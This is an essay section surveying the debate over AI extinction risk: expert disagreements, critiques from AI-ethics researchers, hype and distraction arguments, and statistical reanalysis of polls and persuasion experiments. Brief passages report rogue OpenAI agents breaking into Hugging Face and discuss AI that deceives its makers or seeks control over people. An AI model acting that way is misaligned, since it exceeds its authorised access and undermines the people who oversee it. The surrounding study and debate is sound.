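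The fullest account is a forum post, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), though von Wendt admits that he is "heavily biased" towards Bengio's side. LeCun said that the risk was about as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Hinton's most optimistic estimate, 10 per cent, is ten million times larger, so his disagreement with LeCun can't be an ordinary dispute over data.

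LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. He thought that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future and that people would keep it under control, while she thought that AI would remain subhuman for a long time. Von Wendt reported that Bengio had put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

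The audience voted before and after:

| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67 per cent | 33 per cent |
| After the debate | 64 per cent | 36 per cent |

Munk Debates declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners of its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), with a swing of 3 per cent. Its video shows a vote of 61 to 39. The voting system in the hall had broken down, so people voted by email afterwards, and nobody has said how many did.

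This was meant to be a pre/post design, in which the same people answer the same question before and after they hear something. If many of them didn't reply to the email, the second group differed from the first, and the difference between the two votes may only reflect who replied. Even a random sample of the audience would have needed about 1,000 replies for a 3-point margin of error.

Munk Debates (2023) also says that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but the figures show only the net change. If 20 people in every 100 had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, and 17 had switched the other way, the net change would still have been 3 percentage points, but 37 per cent would have changed their minds.

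There is a simpler explanation that needs no persuasion at all. Suppose that 9 per cent of the people on each side switched at random. About 6 of the 67 supporters would leave and about 3 of the 33 opponents would join:

67 − 6 + 3 = 64

A side that starts with a large majority has more people to lose, so random changes of mind will usually reduce its share. The result is compatible with a narrow win for LeCun and Mitchell and with no effect at all. About two-thirds of a self-selected Toronto audience accepted the motion both before and after hearing one of the best-known sceptics argue against it. The motion didn't specify how likely a "threat" had to be, though, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably have voted either way.

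### Where other prizewinners stand

LeCun is not the only eminent scientist outside the warners' camp, but few of the others agree with him on everything.

John Hopfield, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, holds views close to those of the pioneers who warn about AI. He signed the pause letter of March 2023, though Hinton did not. After winning the prize, he said that, as a physicist, he was "very unnerved" by a technology that nobody controls or understands well enough to know its limits.

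Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award announced in March 2025 for their work on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method on which Bengio's argument relies. Barto told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. He was criticizing the companies' conduct, not predicting extinction, and LeCun could agree with him, given what he says about their sandboxes.

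Sutton agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end, and with Hinton that machines will eventually become more intelligent than people and gain power over them. But he has said for years that we should prepare for this succession and not fear it, since he regards such machines as our descendants. His disagreement with Hinton is about values, so no experiment could resolve it. His view also weakens LeCun's assurance that nobody would be stupid enough to build a machine that takes over, because Sutton, a Turing laureate, has publicly said he does not object to that outcome.

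Fei-Fei Li, the "godmother of AI", has argued that AI policy should rest on science and not science fiction. In 2024 she opposed a California bill on the safety of the largest models because she thought it would hurt universities and open source. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Yet Li then helped lead an expert group for the state's governor, whose 2025 report advised lawmakers to take account of dangers that nobody has observed so far.

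Jürgen Schmidhuber's outlook is closer to LeCun's. He told the *Guardian* in May 2023 that most AI research is about making human lives longer, healthier and easier, and that nobody can stop it anyway. He expects machines to surpass humans but thinks they will then lose interest in us. That isn't much protection, since people have endangered orangutans largely by clearing their forests for other purposes.

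### What the three laureates agree on

Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, compared the laureates more systematically. He used two long interviews with each of them, sorted what they said under 48 topics, and graded how much each man stressed seven broader themes. Hinton discussed existential and long-term risk in 28 passages. LeCun discussed it in five, and did not accept a risk of extinction in any of them. Between 2024 and 2025, Bengio shortened his estimate of how soon superhuman AI might arrive from 5–20 years to 2–10, while LeCun's views hardly changed.

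According to Bojić, all three accept that AI will disrupt the economy, that people will misuse it and that it can damage democratic debate. They also expect great benefits, especially in health, education and science, and see gaps in governance that they want to fill in opposite ways. Hinton spoke of "a world government that works" and Bengio of binding treaties, whereas LeCun wants open-source foundations that no single company controls.

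The agreement is weaker than Bojić's abstract suggests. His table grades LeCun's emphasis on misuse as "low", a grade that also covers topics a speaker largely dismissed. One person did all the coding, and how often someone mentions a subject depends partly on what the interviewer asks. Both LeCun interviews are from 2024, before the events of 2026 that might have tested his views.

The laureates come closest to agreeing about manipulation. Hinton blames recommendation systems that feed people whatever keeps them watching, Bengio fears for democracy, and LeCun fears that a few companies will control what everyone reads. None of these dangers requires AI smarter than people, and other researchers had been documenting them for years before Hinton left Google.

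## Objections from AI ethics researchers and critics of hype

In 2020, when Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. One of their main worries was that a model trained on the internet learns the prejudices of the people who write most of it. Fewer than 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), and 67 per cent of Reddit's users were men. When researchers in California gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "the man worked as", it made him a car salesman, and when they gave it the same words about a woman, it made her a prostitute. Filtering the training text did not easily solve the problem, because the filters also removed words that gay people had reclaimed.

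Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru replied with conditions, such as a more open review process, and said she would consider resigning if Google refused them. Her job ended in December 2020, though she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, who later spoke for the company when Hinton left, said the paper covered "valid concerns" but ignored too much relevant research. In 2021 he apologised for how Google had handled her exit. Early that year, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. The Daily Dot reported that she too had raised ethical concerns, while Google said she had broken its code of conduct.

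### "Hearing it from the father"

Many people remembered Gebru and Mitchell when Hinton became front-page news in May 2023. Meredith Whittaker was the harshest of them. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, though the company says she chose to leave. She is now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the Signal messaging app. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she described Hinton's interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour from someone who didn't really show up" when younger colleagues were risking their careers. She argued that anyone who keeps quiet while a company retaliates is "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". She also said that women, particularly women of colour,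 had generally raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI, but that people believed them only when "hearing it from the father".

Hinton had already answered part of this on CNN. According to an opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023), he said that Gebru and her colleagues had "rather different concerns from mine", which were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over, and that it is easier to speak up after leaving. That August he told Rolling Stone that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had not commented on her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He also said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", though he still thought them a lesser threat to humanity than AI much smarter than people.

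This is a weak excuse for his silence. Hinton could have objected to Google's demand over the paper without settling the dispute about whether Gebru had resigned. As a vice president with a Turing Award, he could have spoken up for her at far less risk than most of her defenders. It is easier to voice concerns after leaving, as he says, but Gebru voiced hers while she could still lose her job.

Thousands of people signed a petition in her support, and MIT Technology Review (2020) interviewed her at length within two weeks, so "ignored" is too strong a word. But she lacked the support of powerful people inside the company and received far less attention than Hinton. Hinton could have let his colleagues down and still be right that a machine with goals may seek control.

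The dispute is partly over the word "existential". Hinton uses it for threats to the survival of humanity. Whittaker uses it for threats to particular people's lives and livelihoods, and she summed up his attitude as "Those aren't existential to me". Porcha Woodruff's arrest is an example of the second kind of threat. In 2023, police in Detroit arrested her when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours because of a false match by facial-recognition software. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown years earlier that such software misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of white men.

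The remaining disagreement is about facts. Whittaker sees no evidence that large models have a "spark of consciousness", and she points out that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton's 2023 arguments do not depend on machines being conscious, so her first point does not answer them. Her second point is stronger, and OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI was slow to recognise the agents as its own, and people will not unplug a system until they notice a reason to.

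### Hero scientists

Kyunghyun Cho, an associate professor at New York University, objected to the father figures for a different reason. He had worked under Bengio on translation networks, and he told VentureBeat in June 2023 that he had "immense respect" for Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. But he disliked the press's treatment of them, which he called "a kind of heroism in science". He said no scientist has ever emerged from a laboratory after twenty years with a finished thinking machine, because the work is done by thousands of people over decades. He also noticed that the open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top.

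Cho accepted that a rogue AI could be dangerous. But he thought estimates of how likely and how bad a future would be are partly subjective, so one person's estimate, including his own, should not count for much. "My authority is not well-calibrated," he said, so he does not really tell people how risky he thinks AI is.

Hinton shares Cho's dislike of stories with a single hero. Surveys give every scientist an equal say, but they support Cho less than he might expect. Cho agreed with a colleague that the alarmed were "a fringe group", even within machine learning. In the AI Impacts survey later that year, more than a third of those who replied put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or higher. The share would fall to roughly 6 per cent, which would be a fringe, if the five in six who didn't reply were all unworried, but that is hard to believe.

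Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has criticised "AI panic" since 2023, makes almost the opposite complaint in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). She objects that a documentary placed Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted AI doom and whom she introduces as the author of a Harry Potter fanfic. But if credentials should decide who gets time in a film, Hinton and Bengio should get a great deal of it. Critics of the coverage can't consistently argue both that eminence counts for little, as Cho does, and that the press should respect it more.

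Weiss-Blatt has a stronger point about signatures. On the *Publications* page of her website, she repeats a remark she made to *WIRED*, that many professors who sign open letters have other concerns but "lent their name and credibility to the extreme AI doomers". This may well be true of the pause letter of March 2023, which mentioned several dangers. It is much less plausible for the statement that followed in May, whose only sentence is about extinction.

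Researchers may also need less fame than they once did to draw attention to a warning about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher whom few people outside the field had heard of, quit Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. When Mrinank Sharma left the same company that February with a similar warning, his post had about a million views in its first two days, Fortune (2026) reports. Views are a poor measure of readers, and Coxon's warning spread much further after Evan Hubinger, a team leader still at Anthropic, backed it.

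### Does fear sell AI?

When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it in the week of Coxon's post. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that helps such companies by taking their boasts about their technology at face value and turning the promises into threats, without asking whether the technology works. The host of a Vice podcast, introducing Vinsel, said we hear that social media or AI could ruin us all, but "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

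Weiss-Blatt applied a similar idea to AI in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023. Using Sam Altman as her main example, she concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing". She borrowed the reasoning from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had written about the fear that Facebook's advertising tools could swing elections. He argued that this fear was good for Facebook because any advertiser would like a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Similarly, investors and engineers may be drawn to a company whose product is supposedly powerful enough to end the world.

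Hinton does not fit this account, which Weiss-Blatt wrote before he resigned. He had no product to sell and had just left a company that did. Her other category, people whose income depends on panic, fits him a little better now that a foundation supports his advocacy. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks reporters to find out who is warning, which ideas shaped the warning and who pays for it. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, told VentureBeat that more than 90 per cent of its money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, supports Hinton's speaking.

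Reporters should mention this because it may help explain why the warnings are so loud. They should also ask the same question of people who reassure the public. Weiss-Blatt co-wrote a 2024 report on "the AI technopanic" for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology.

Criti-hype is a better objection when it doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. A sincere scientist can unintentionally advertise someone else's product, much as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted language models, claims that something like this has already done damage. He describes a dispute in which Dario Amodei resisted the American government's use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to Altman,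 who signed a weaker contract. Marcus writes that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", since doomers had kept telling Washington that these systems would change the world. He needs the "perhaps", because armies wanted drones and surveillance long before Washington heard warnings of AI doom.

The cruder form of the objection, which treats all the warnings as a sales technique, fits poorly with how the industry behaves. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers, whose executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that the AI industry instead avoids regulation by flooding the public with talk of future risks. But the cigarette makers played down the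 danger because talk of danger scares customers and attracts regulators, and it is not obvious why AI should be different. If warnings of doom sold AI, one would expect every company to use them, yet Meta employed LeCun, who called such fears ridiculous, for more than a decade.

Some of the industry's fiercest critics also reject the objection. Hagen Blix and Glimmer write in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that declaring doomerism to be advertising "falls woefully short". They worry about an AI job crisis and about people who lose their visas because an AI tool flagged something they said. Those harms are real because employers and officials act on what the tools produce, and calling AI a con does little to prevent them.

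### The distraction argument

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Cho had already told VentureBeat that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the whole transcript of a Senate hearing on AI, and said that when Senator Lindsey Graham raised the military use of AI, which is already happening, Altman could not offer a single proposal for regulating it.

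*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, replies directly to the *Nature* editorial and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. It relies on the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The rule is sound, and it answers the editorial's complaint that the danger is speculative. It doesn't answer Cho's complaint, because time in a Senate hearing is limited and the two kinds of risk compete for it.

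The distraction argument is partly a claim about cause and effect, which evidence can test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, including that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these draw attention away from present harms. Each step could be wrong. The paper suggests a simpler alternative to the first, that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was going. Even if the talk did raise investment, critics would still have to show that more investment reduces attention to present harms.

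The best experiments so far are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

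Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

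The table gives the difference between the group that read about existential risk and the control group:

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

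Only three of these figures (+0.28, +0.25 and +0.18) remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce worry about anything else, and in February they slightly increased worry about immediate harms too. In the June study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

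One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and after the correction this just missed the usual threshold for significance (0.051 against 0.05). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The published figures allow a rough check on how much the June study rules out. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero:

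standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.145

95 per cent range ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or about −0.17 to +0.39

So the June data are hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42, but they are consistent with a drop of up to about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale.

The method also changed between May, when each participant rated one statement of each kind, and June, when each rated all of them. The longer list may have reminded people of harms that the headlines had distracted them from. Any survey that asks about bias also draws attention to it. These experiments show what people think of immediate harms when asked about them a few minutes after reading five headlines, but not what they would have thought about unprompted or after a year of such headlines.

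The bigger gap concerns institutions. Hoes and Gilardi's participants evidently could worry about two things at once, but a front page has room for only a few stories and a committee has limited time. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, the experiments count against a simple story about individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

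There is little evidence on whether the warnings distracted institutions from present harms, and it is mixed. Cho's Senate hearing is some evidence that they did. However, Ryazanov and colleagues found that press warnings increased after ChatGPT, and much of the increase came from concrete abuses such as fraud. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. This suggests that legislators were alert to the danger of distraction, though they may also have seen it happen. A proper test would compare the hearing time and research money devoted to present harms before and after May 2023.

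### Where the sides have moved closer

The two camps have wanted some of the same things from the start. The month Hinton left Google, Fortune (2023) counted Gebru among the "many voices clamoring for urgent regulation" of AI. Before ChatGPT, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the political and social damage AI does now could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic badly, even without superintelligent AI.

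Whittaker and Bengio have both come to put pressure on the laboratories by trying to deprive them of people they can't easily replace. Whittaker said in 2023 that the power to stop a company lies in its workers, who can withhold their labour together, because "without people doing it, it doesn't happen". She wanted workers to organise and refuse, whereas Bengio's open letter of October 2026 asks individuals to leave.

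Even some who find the warnings absurd now want someone to step in. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in his open appeal to them, *Dear AI Companies*. After Anthropic employees said publicly that their work might kill everyone, he called this his "last straw" in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He doesn't believe in the catastrophe, but he thinks that people who do and carry on regardless are "far too weird" to be trusted with the technology.

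People who agree that AI needs a regulator may still disagree about what it should look for first. Gebru's work suggests testing whether a system treats people fairly, and Hinton's suggests testing whether it would deceive its makers. An agency that had to approve models before release, as Hinton proposes, could require both tests.

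## Effects on public opinion

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that by September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Hinton and Bengio had been warning of this for more than three years. They probably helped to persuade some people, but nobody has measured how many, and most of the evidence can't separate their influence from that of ChatGPT and other AI news.

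### What would show an effect

The best test of how these warnings affect public opinion would be an experiment that randomly assigned people to read a warning from Hinton, the same warning from a scientist they had never heard of, or an unrelated article. The last group, the control, would show how much people's answers change without a warning. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance would have to come from what they read.

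The next best test would be to ask the same question in the same way just before and just after a warning made the news. Hinton's departure from Google suited this well, because the public learned of it on a single day, 1 May 2023. A polling firm that was interviewing people that week could have compared answers from 30 April with those from 3 May.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the pioneers' warnings on public opinion. The research consists of small surveys, national polls that ask different questions months apart, and several experiments that either lack a control group or don't test whether it matters who gives the warning.

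### Unprompted mentions of AI

The most useful survey series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI. Spontaneous awareness is the share of people who name AI, including those who answer "robots" or "computers" but not "technology". Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the five readings so far. The margins of error are calculated here from the sample sizes.

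| Survey | Named AI | Change | Margin of error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7 per cent | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12 per cent | +5 points | ± 4 |
| April 2024 | 15 per cent | +3 points | ± 5 |
| December 2025 | 24 per cent | +9 points | ± 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34 per cent | +10 points | ± 7 |

The margin shows how far a change could be off simply because of who happened to take part. For two surveys with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sample sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, it is:

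margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The Observatory surveyed 350 people in April 2023 and about 300 a year later, so for the change between those surveys:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/350 + 0.15 × 0.85/300) ≈ 0.053, or about 5 points

The true change that year was therefore probably between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 8. In the same year, Hinton left Google, he and Bengio signed the extinction statement, and Britain held the Bletchley Park summit. The measured rise was the smallest in the series and the only one that could easily be due to chance.

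This doesn't show that the warnings had no effect, because a real rise of 6 or 7 points would also fit the data. Awareness could also have jumped in May 2023 and fallen back by the April 2024 survey, almost a year after Hinton's departure. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, cites earlier research in which only about half of the effects of such messages lasted. The Observatory would have needed about 2,000 people in each survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 3 points.

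The rise from 24 to 34 per cent is very probably real, since even the low end of the estimated range is a 3-point increase. But the Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI, a "rogue AI summer" and the press coverage of both caused it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Hinton and Bengio commented on the attack, but people would have heard about it without them.

The first rise, from 7 to 12 per cent, came before Hinton left Google. The Observatory thinks it may be due to ChatGPT, which at least 80 per cent of the April 2023 participants had heard of. (It reports 178 per cent growth, but the second figure is 178 per cent *of* the first, so the growth was 78 per cent.) The pause letter that Bengio signed and Hinton's CBS interview also came between these two surveys and may have contributed, but the data can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

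The sample is also a problem. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and doesn't claim that its sample matches the population. In a comment on Otto's summary, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, warned that Prolific's users are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74 per cent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

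This matters more now than it did in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Suppose, as a simplification, that Biden voters answered like liberals and Trump voters like conservatives:

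evenly split sample: from 43.5 to 52.5 per cent, a rise of 9 points

sample with 74 per cent Biden voters: from 42.8 to 56.6 per cent, a rise of 14 points

A sample like Prolific's could therefore exaggerate the rise by about half. The Observatory asked a different question, so the size of its error is unknown, but the error is probably in the same direction.

Otto wrote in December 2025 that some participants clearly did not take the questions seriously. He didn't think the latest percentage meant much by itself, and he puts more trust in the trend. Trusting the trend is reasonable as long as the mix of people on Prolific has not changed much.

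### National polls around May 2023

National pollsters have larger and better-balanced samples, but the wording and timing of their questions don't isolate the effect of the warnings either. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By early August 2023, 52 per cent were. Pew surveyed about 11,000 people each time, so sampling error cannot explain the 14-point rise.

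Hinton's warnings might explain some of the rise in concern, but ChatGPT was only two weeks old at the time of the first poll, and most Americans had probably not yet tried it. The poll question also covers every kind of worry, from job losses to cheating at school. Pew's figure for concern was 50 per cent in 2025, so it had stopped rising, although Hinton had won a Nobel Prize and was still giving warnings.

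Two other polls were taken much closer to 1 May. In early April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Between 9 and 15 May, just after Hinton's interviews, an Ipsos poll for Reuters found that 61 per cent thought AI could threaten the future of humanity. The 15-point difference is not a reliable measure of Hinton's influence. A person can agree that AI poses some risk to humanity without being concerned that it will kill everyone, so the Ipsos question would probably have drawn more agreement even if nobody had changed their mind.

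After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May, pollsters asked the public whether they agreed with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In a July YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70 per cent of 1,001 voters agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites that poll and a 2024 survey in which only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

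In April 2023, the month before the statement came out, about 12 per cent of the Observatory's sample named AI as a cause of extinction without being prompted. The 59 per cent agreement with the statement was higher mostly because respondents were shown the danger rather than having to think of it themselves. Many people will agree that a serious-sounding danger should be a priority when asked about it, so agreement with the statement is a poor measure of how far the warnings had spread.

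Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, often mentioning climate change. Another 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. About 9 per cent said people would stay in control, which is also LeCun's view. Distrust of the scientists who signed was not a recurring reason, so more eminent signatories would probably not have persuaded many of these people.

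### The "godfather" article against six others

The only test that used a news story about Hinton by itself took place in April 2023, a few weeks before he left Google. The Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos about AI each, with 50 people per item. One item was a Fox News article about Hinton's warning in a CBS interview that March, with the word "godfather" in its headline.

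The Observatory used a pre/post design, as the Munk Debate did. It counted a person's awareness as raised if they added AI to their list of extinction risks or moved it higher on the list. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Awareness raised | Mean estimate of extinction | Mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
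| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52 per cent | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48 per cent | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48 per cent | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48 per cent | +11 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article, on Hinton | about 30 per cent | about +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video, on the White House | about 30 per cent | about +8 points | +0.7 |

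The seventh item, another *Time* article, raised the mean estimate by about 4 points and concern by 1.3. Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, co-wrote the article and posts the Observatory's results under his first name.

The Fox article featuring Hinton was among the least persuasive, but this may reflect distrust of Fox rather than of Hinton. Only 55 per cent of its readers had some trust in Fox, compared with more than 80 per cent for *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*. A Fox video that had nothing to do with Hinton raised awareness in the same small share of people. Prolific's users lean liberal, so they may have discounted anything from Fox. Distrust does not fully explain the results, however, because the same video raised estimates of extinction risk about as much as *The Economist* did.

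The groups were also far too small to rank. In a group of 50, 30 per cent is 15 people and 52 per cent is 26. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.52 × 0.48/50) ≈ 0.19

The Observatory's whole ranking could be little more than luck. The gap of 22 points, give or take 19, would look just big enough to be real if the two items had been chosen in advance, but they are the best and one of the two worst out of seven. If all seven items were equally good and raised awareness in 42 per cent of all possible readers, the results for groups of 50 would still have a standard error of about 7 points, and the gap between the highest and the lowest would typically be about 19 points, nearly as large as the one the Observatory found.

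To separate Hinton's effect on readers from Fox's, researchers would have to print the same article under different mastheads and attribute the same words to different people. With about 350 people reading each version, they would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a result of 30 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Field used a broadly similar design in his survey of AI experts, randomly assigning them to read one of four texts. A *WIRED* article about AI that did not discuss extinction served as the baseline.

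The Observatory had no baseline. People who have just read that AI may wipe out humanity will think of AI when someone asks them, minutes later, what could wipe out humanity. This shows that they remember the article, but not whether they believe it. The scoring also counts everyone whose awareness rose without subtracting anyone whose awareness fell. If some people answer a little differently each time they are asked, this method counts part of that variation as an effect.

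The Observatory's previous test, in December 2022, allows a rough comparison with another famous scientist, Stephen Hawking. According to Otto, the mean estimate of the likelihood of extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent among 500 American and Dutch participants, who each saw one of ten items. A commenter on his summary thought a CNN video about Hawking had done especially well because of Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another commenter replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had done nothing remarkable, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker who spoke well. The second commenter was right to be cautious, but his own comparison was no stronger because only 50 people saw each item.

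### Whether "experts say so" persuades

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested arguments instead of news stories. Two researchers asked Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. Ten of the arguments were that AI was dangerous. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but was only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

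In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 points. Counting only the people who moved up, as the Observatory did, would show an effect on one person in five, although people who moved down cancelled most of that movement. Two of the real arguments raised estimates less than the control argument did, and participants found the control more compelling than most of the real arguments.

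The argument from expert opinion did worst. AI Impacts finds this interesting because expert opinion is the argument people use most often in public to justify concern about existential risk. It is also the argument closest to the one implied by headlines about a "godfather of AI".

This is consistent with the public listening to experts. The argument told participants that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5 per cent as an example. Participants' own median estimate beforehand was 11 per cent, and their mean was 24 per cent. A reader of the post, who thinks the argument lowered estimates, suggested that people had moved towards the experts' figure. Someone who starts at 24 per cent and trusts the experts should lower their estimate on hearing 5 per cent. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is also below the participants' mean, so his figure could reassure many people.

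The evidence is thin because each argument had only about 45 readers on average. The estimates were also unstable. People gave much lower figures when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1 per cent" than when they typed a number. In an early round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. One participant called an argument highly compelling, then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. The p(doom) of someone who has never thought about the question may depend partly on the survey's format.

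### A talk at Harvard and a packet of alarming articles

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions.

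Of roughly 180 people, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50 to 70, but this is a single step, because participants chose among broad ranges and these are the midpoints of neighbouring ones.

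The people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most. Among 15 who had heard only a little about it, the mean score rose by 12 points and nobody's score fell. Among 10 self-described experts, nobody's score rose and two fell. If this pattern is general, Hinton's main advantage as a messenger would be that he reaches people through newspapers and television who would never go to a lecture on AI risk.

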